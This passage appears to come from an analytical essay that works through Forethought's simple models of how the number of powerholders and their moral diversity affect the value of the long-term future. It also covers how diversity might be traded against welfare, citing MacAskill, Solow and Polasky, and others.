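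In its main model, bodhisattvas hold the correct view. "Rivals" want the same distant galaxies for incompatible purposes, such as keeping them pristine. Everyone else is an "easygoer", content with resources closer to home. The future's value is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected value with N powerholders is

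[p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The second factor is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. If each type makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value is about 0.01 with 100 powerholders, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.43 with 10,000, and it levels off at 0.5. Forethought's rough estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, so the number of powerholders at which the value levels off deserves little weight.

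Having more powerholders could also help them pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of value from spending a dollar on private goals, and a smaller amount m whenever anyone spends a dollar on a shared goal. If all N people spend a dollar on the shared goal, each gives up 1 unit and gets mN. This is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m, so a shared goal with m = 0.001 needs 1,000 people. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, which suggests that adding powerholders keeps helping up to about a million.

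Disagreement may also improve people's values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers has nobody to argue with, and Forethought expects most of this problem to disappear with 10 to 100 powerholders. A larger group is more likely to include an advocate for a rare view that contains an important insight. But some powerholders might have AI systems search every known value system for insights, and if at least one does, extra advocates add little. Forethought therefore expects this benefit to stop growing at around 10,000 people.

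But each new powerholder might be a "destroyer", someone able and willing to ruin everything. If 1 in 100,000 people were destroyers, the expected value would be about 0.39 with 10,000 powerholders and 0.18 with 100,000. Forethought doubts that one person could do so much damage. Its overall range reflects both the benefits of adding powerholders, which continue up to a million, and the risk from destroyers, which could make numbers above 10,000 harmful.

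The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. It also depends on how well large groups can make deals and whether anyone can stop someone from causing destruction. Forethought's best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is higher than the models suggest.

The models also include the number of people but not the distances between their value systems. Suppose the 10,000 powerholders form 100 factions of 100 people, and everyone in a faction has the same values. There are then only 100 independent chances of getting a bodhisattva, so the expected value drops from 0.43 to 0.01.

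Similarity also affects which deals people make. In an example from Forethought, people value national glory at 80 percent of their favorite private goal, and matter arranged to produce pleasure at 11 percent. Ten people from ten countries would get 1.1 units each from cooperating on pleasure, compared with 1 unit each alone. Forethought claims that twenty people, two from each country, would choose national glory instead. By its own numbers, though, they would still choose pleasure, because they would get 2.2 units each from it and 1.6 from glory. A group of ten would choose glory if its members were more alike. With two people from each of five countries, they would get 1.6 units each from glory and 1.1 from pleasure.

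A distance-based measure could improve these models, and Solow and Polasky's is a natural candidate because it was designed for insurance. But its score would be valuable only as a sign that a good value system is probably present. If we already knew which people were bodhisattvas, the best choice under the model would be to give them all the power, regardless of how that affected diversity.

### How much welfare a point of diversity is worth

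If diversity does have value of its own, comparing futures requires an exchange rate between diversity and everything else. The simplest formula is

total value = welfare + λ × diversity,

where λ is the amount of welfare that one point of diversity is worth. Suppose the competitive future with A, B and C has 100 units of welfare and a diversity of 18, while the locked-in future with A and D has 97 units and a diversity of 20. The locked-in future is better only if λ is more than 1.5.

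A distance measure does not determine what λ should be. λ has no meaning until we fix the scale of the distances, because doubling them all would halve the λ needed to prefer the locked-in future. A diversity function therefore removes only part of the fuzziness that Metrick and Weitzman complained about.

The philosophers who value diversity offer little guidance on how large λ should be. Livermore leaves the trade-off open. Baum and Owe differ from each other. One would use diversity only to break ties, which makes λ effectively zero whenever welfare differs at all, and the other would give λ a small value.

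The Saturation View has no separate λ, but the function that turns welfare into value has the same effect. In the nine-cell grid, 20 units of welfare spread over eight types score 6.04, more than any amount of welfare in a single type could score. If we replaced x/(x + 1) with x/(x + 1,000), the same score would require 20,000 units. MacAskill's theory doesn't determine which function is right.

One could try to estimate λ by asking people how much welfare they would give up to add a value system to a world. Adding B to a world with A, C and D raises diversity by 2, adding C to a world with A and D raises it by 6, and adding D to a world with only A raises it by 10. Someone who would give up 1, 3 and 5 units of welfare for these additions has a λ of 0.5. If the answers were 1, 3 and 20 instead, D might be farther from A than we thought, or the person might value D for reasons other than diversity.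 We would need to ask further questions to find out which.
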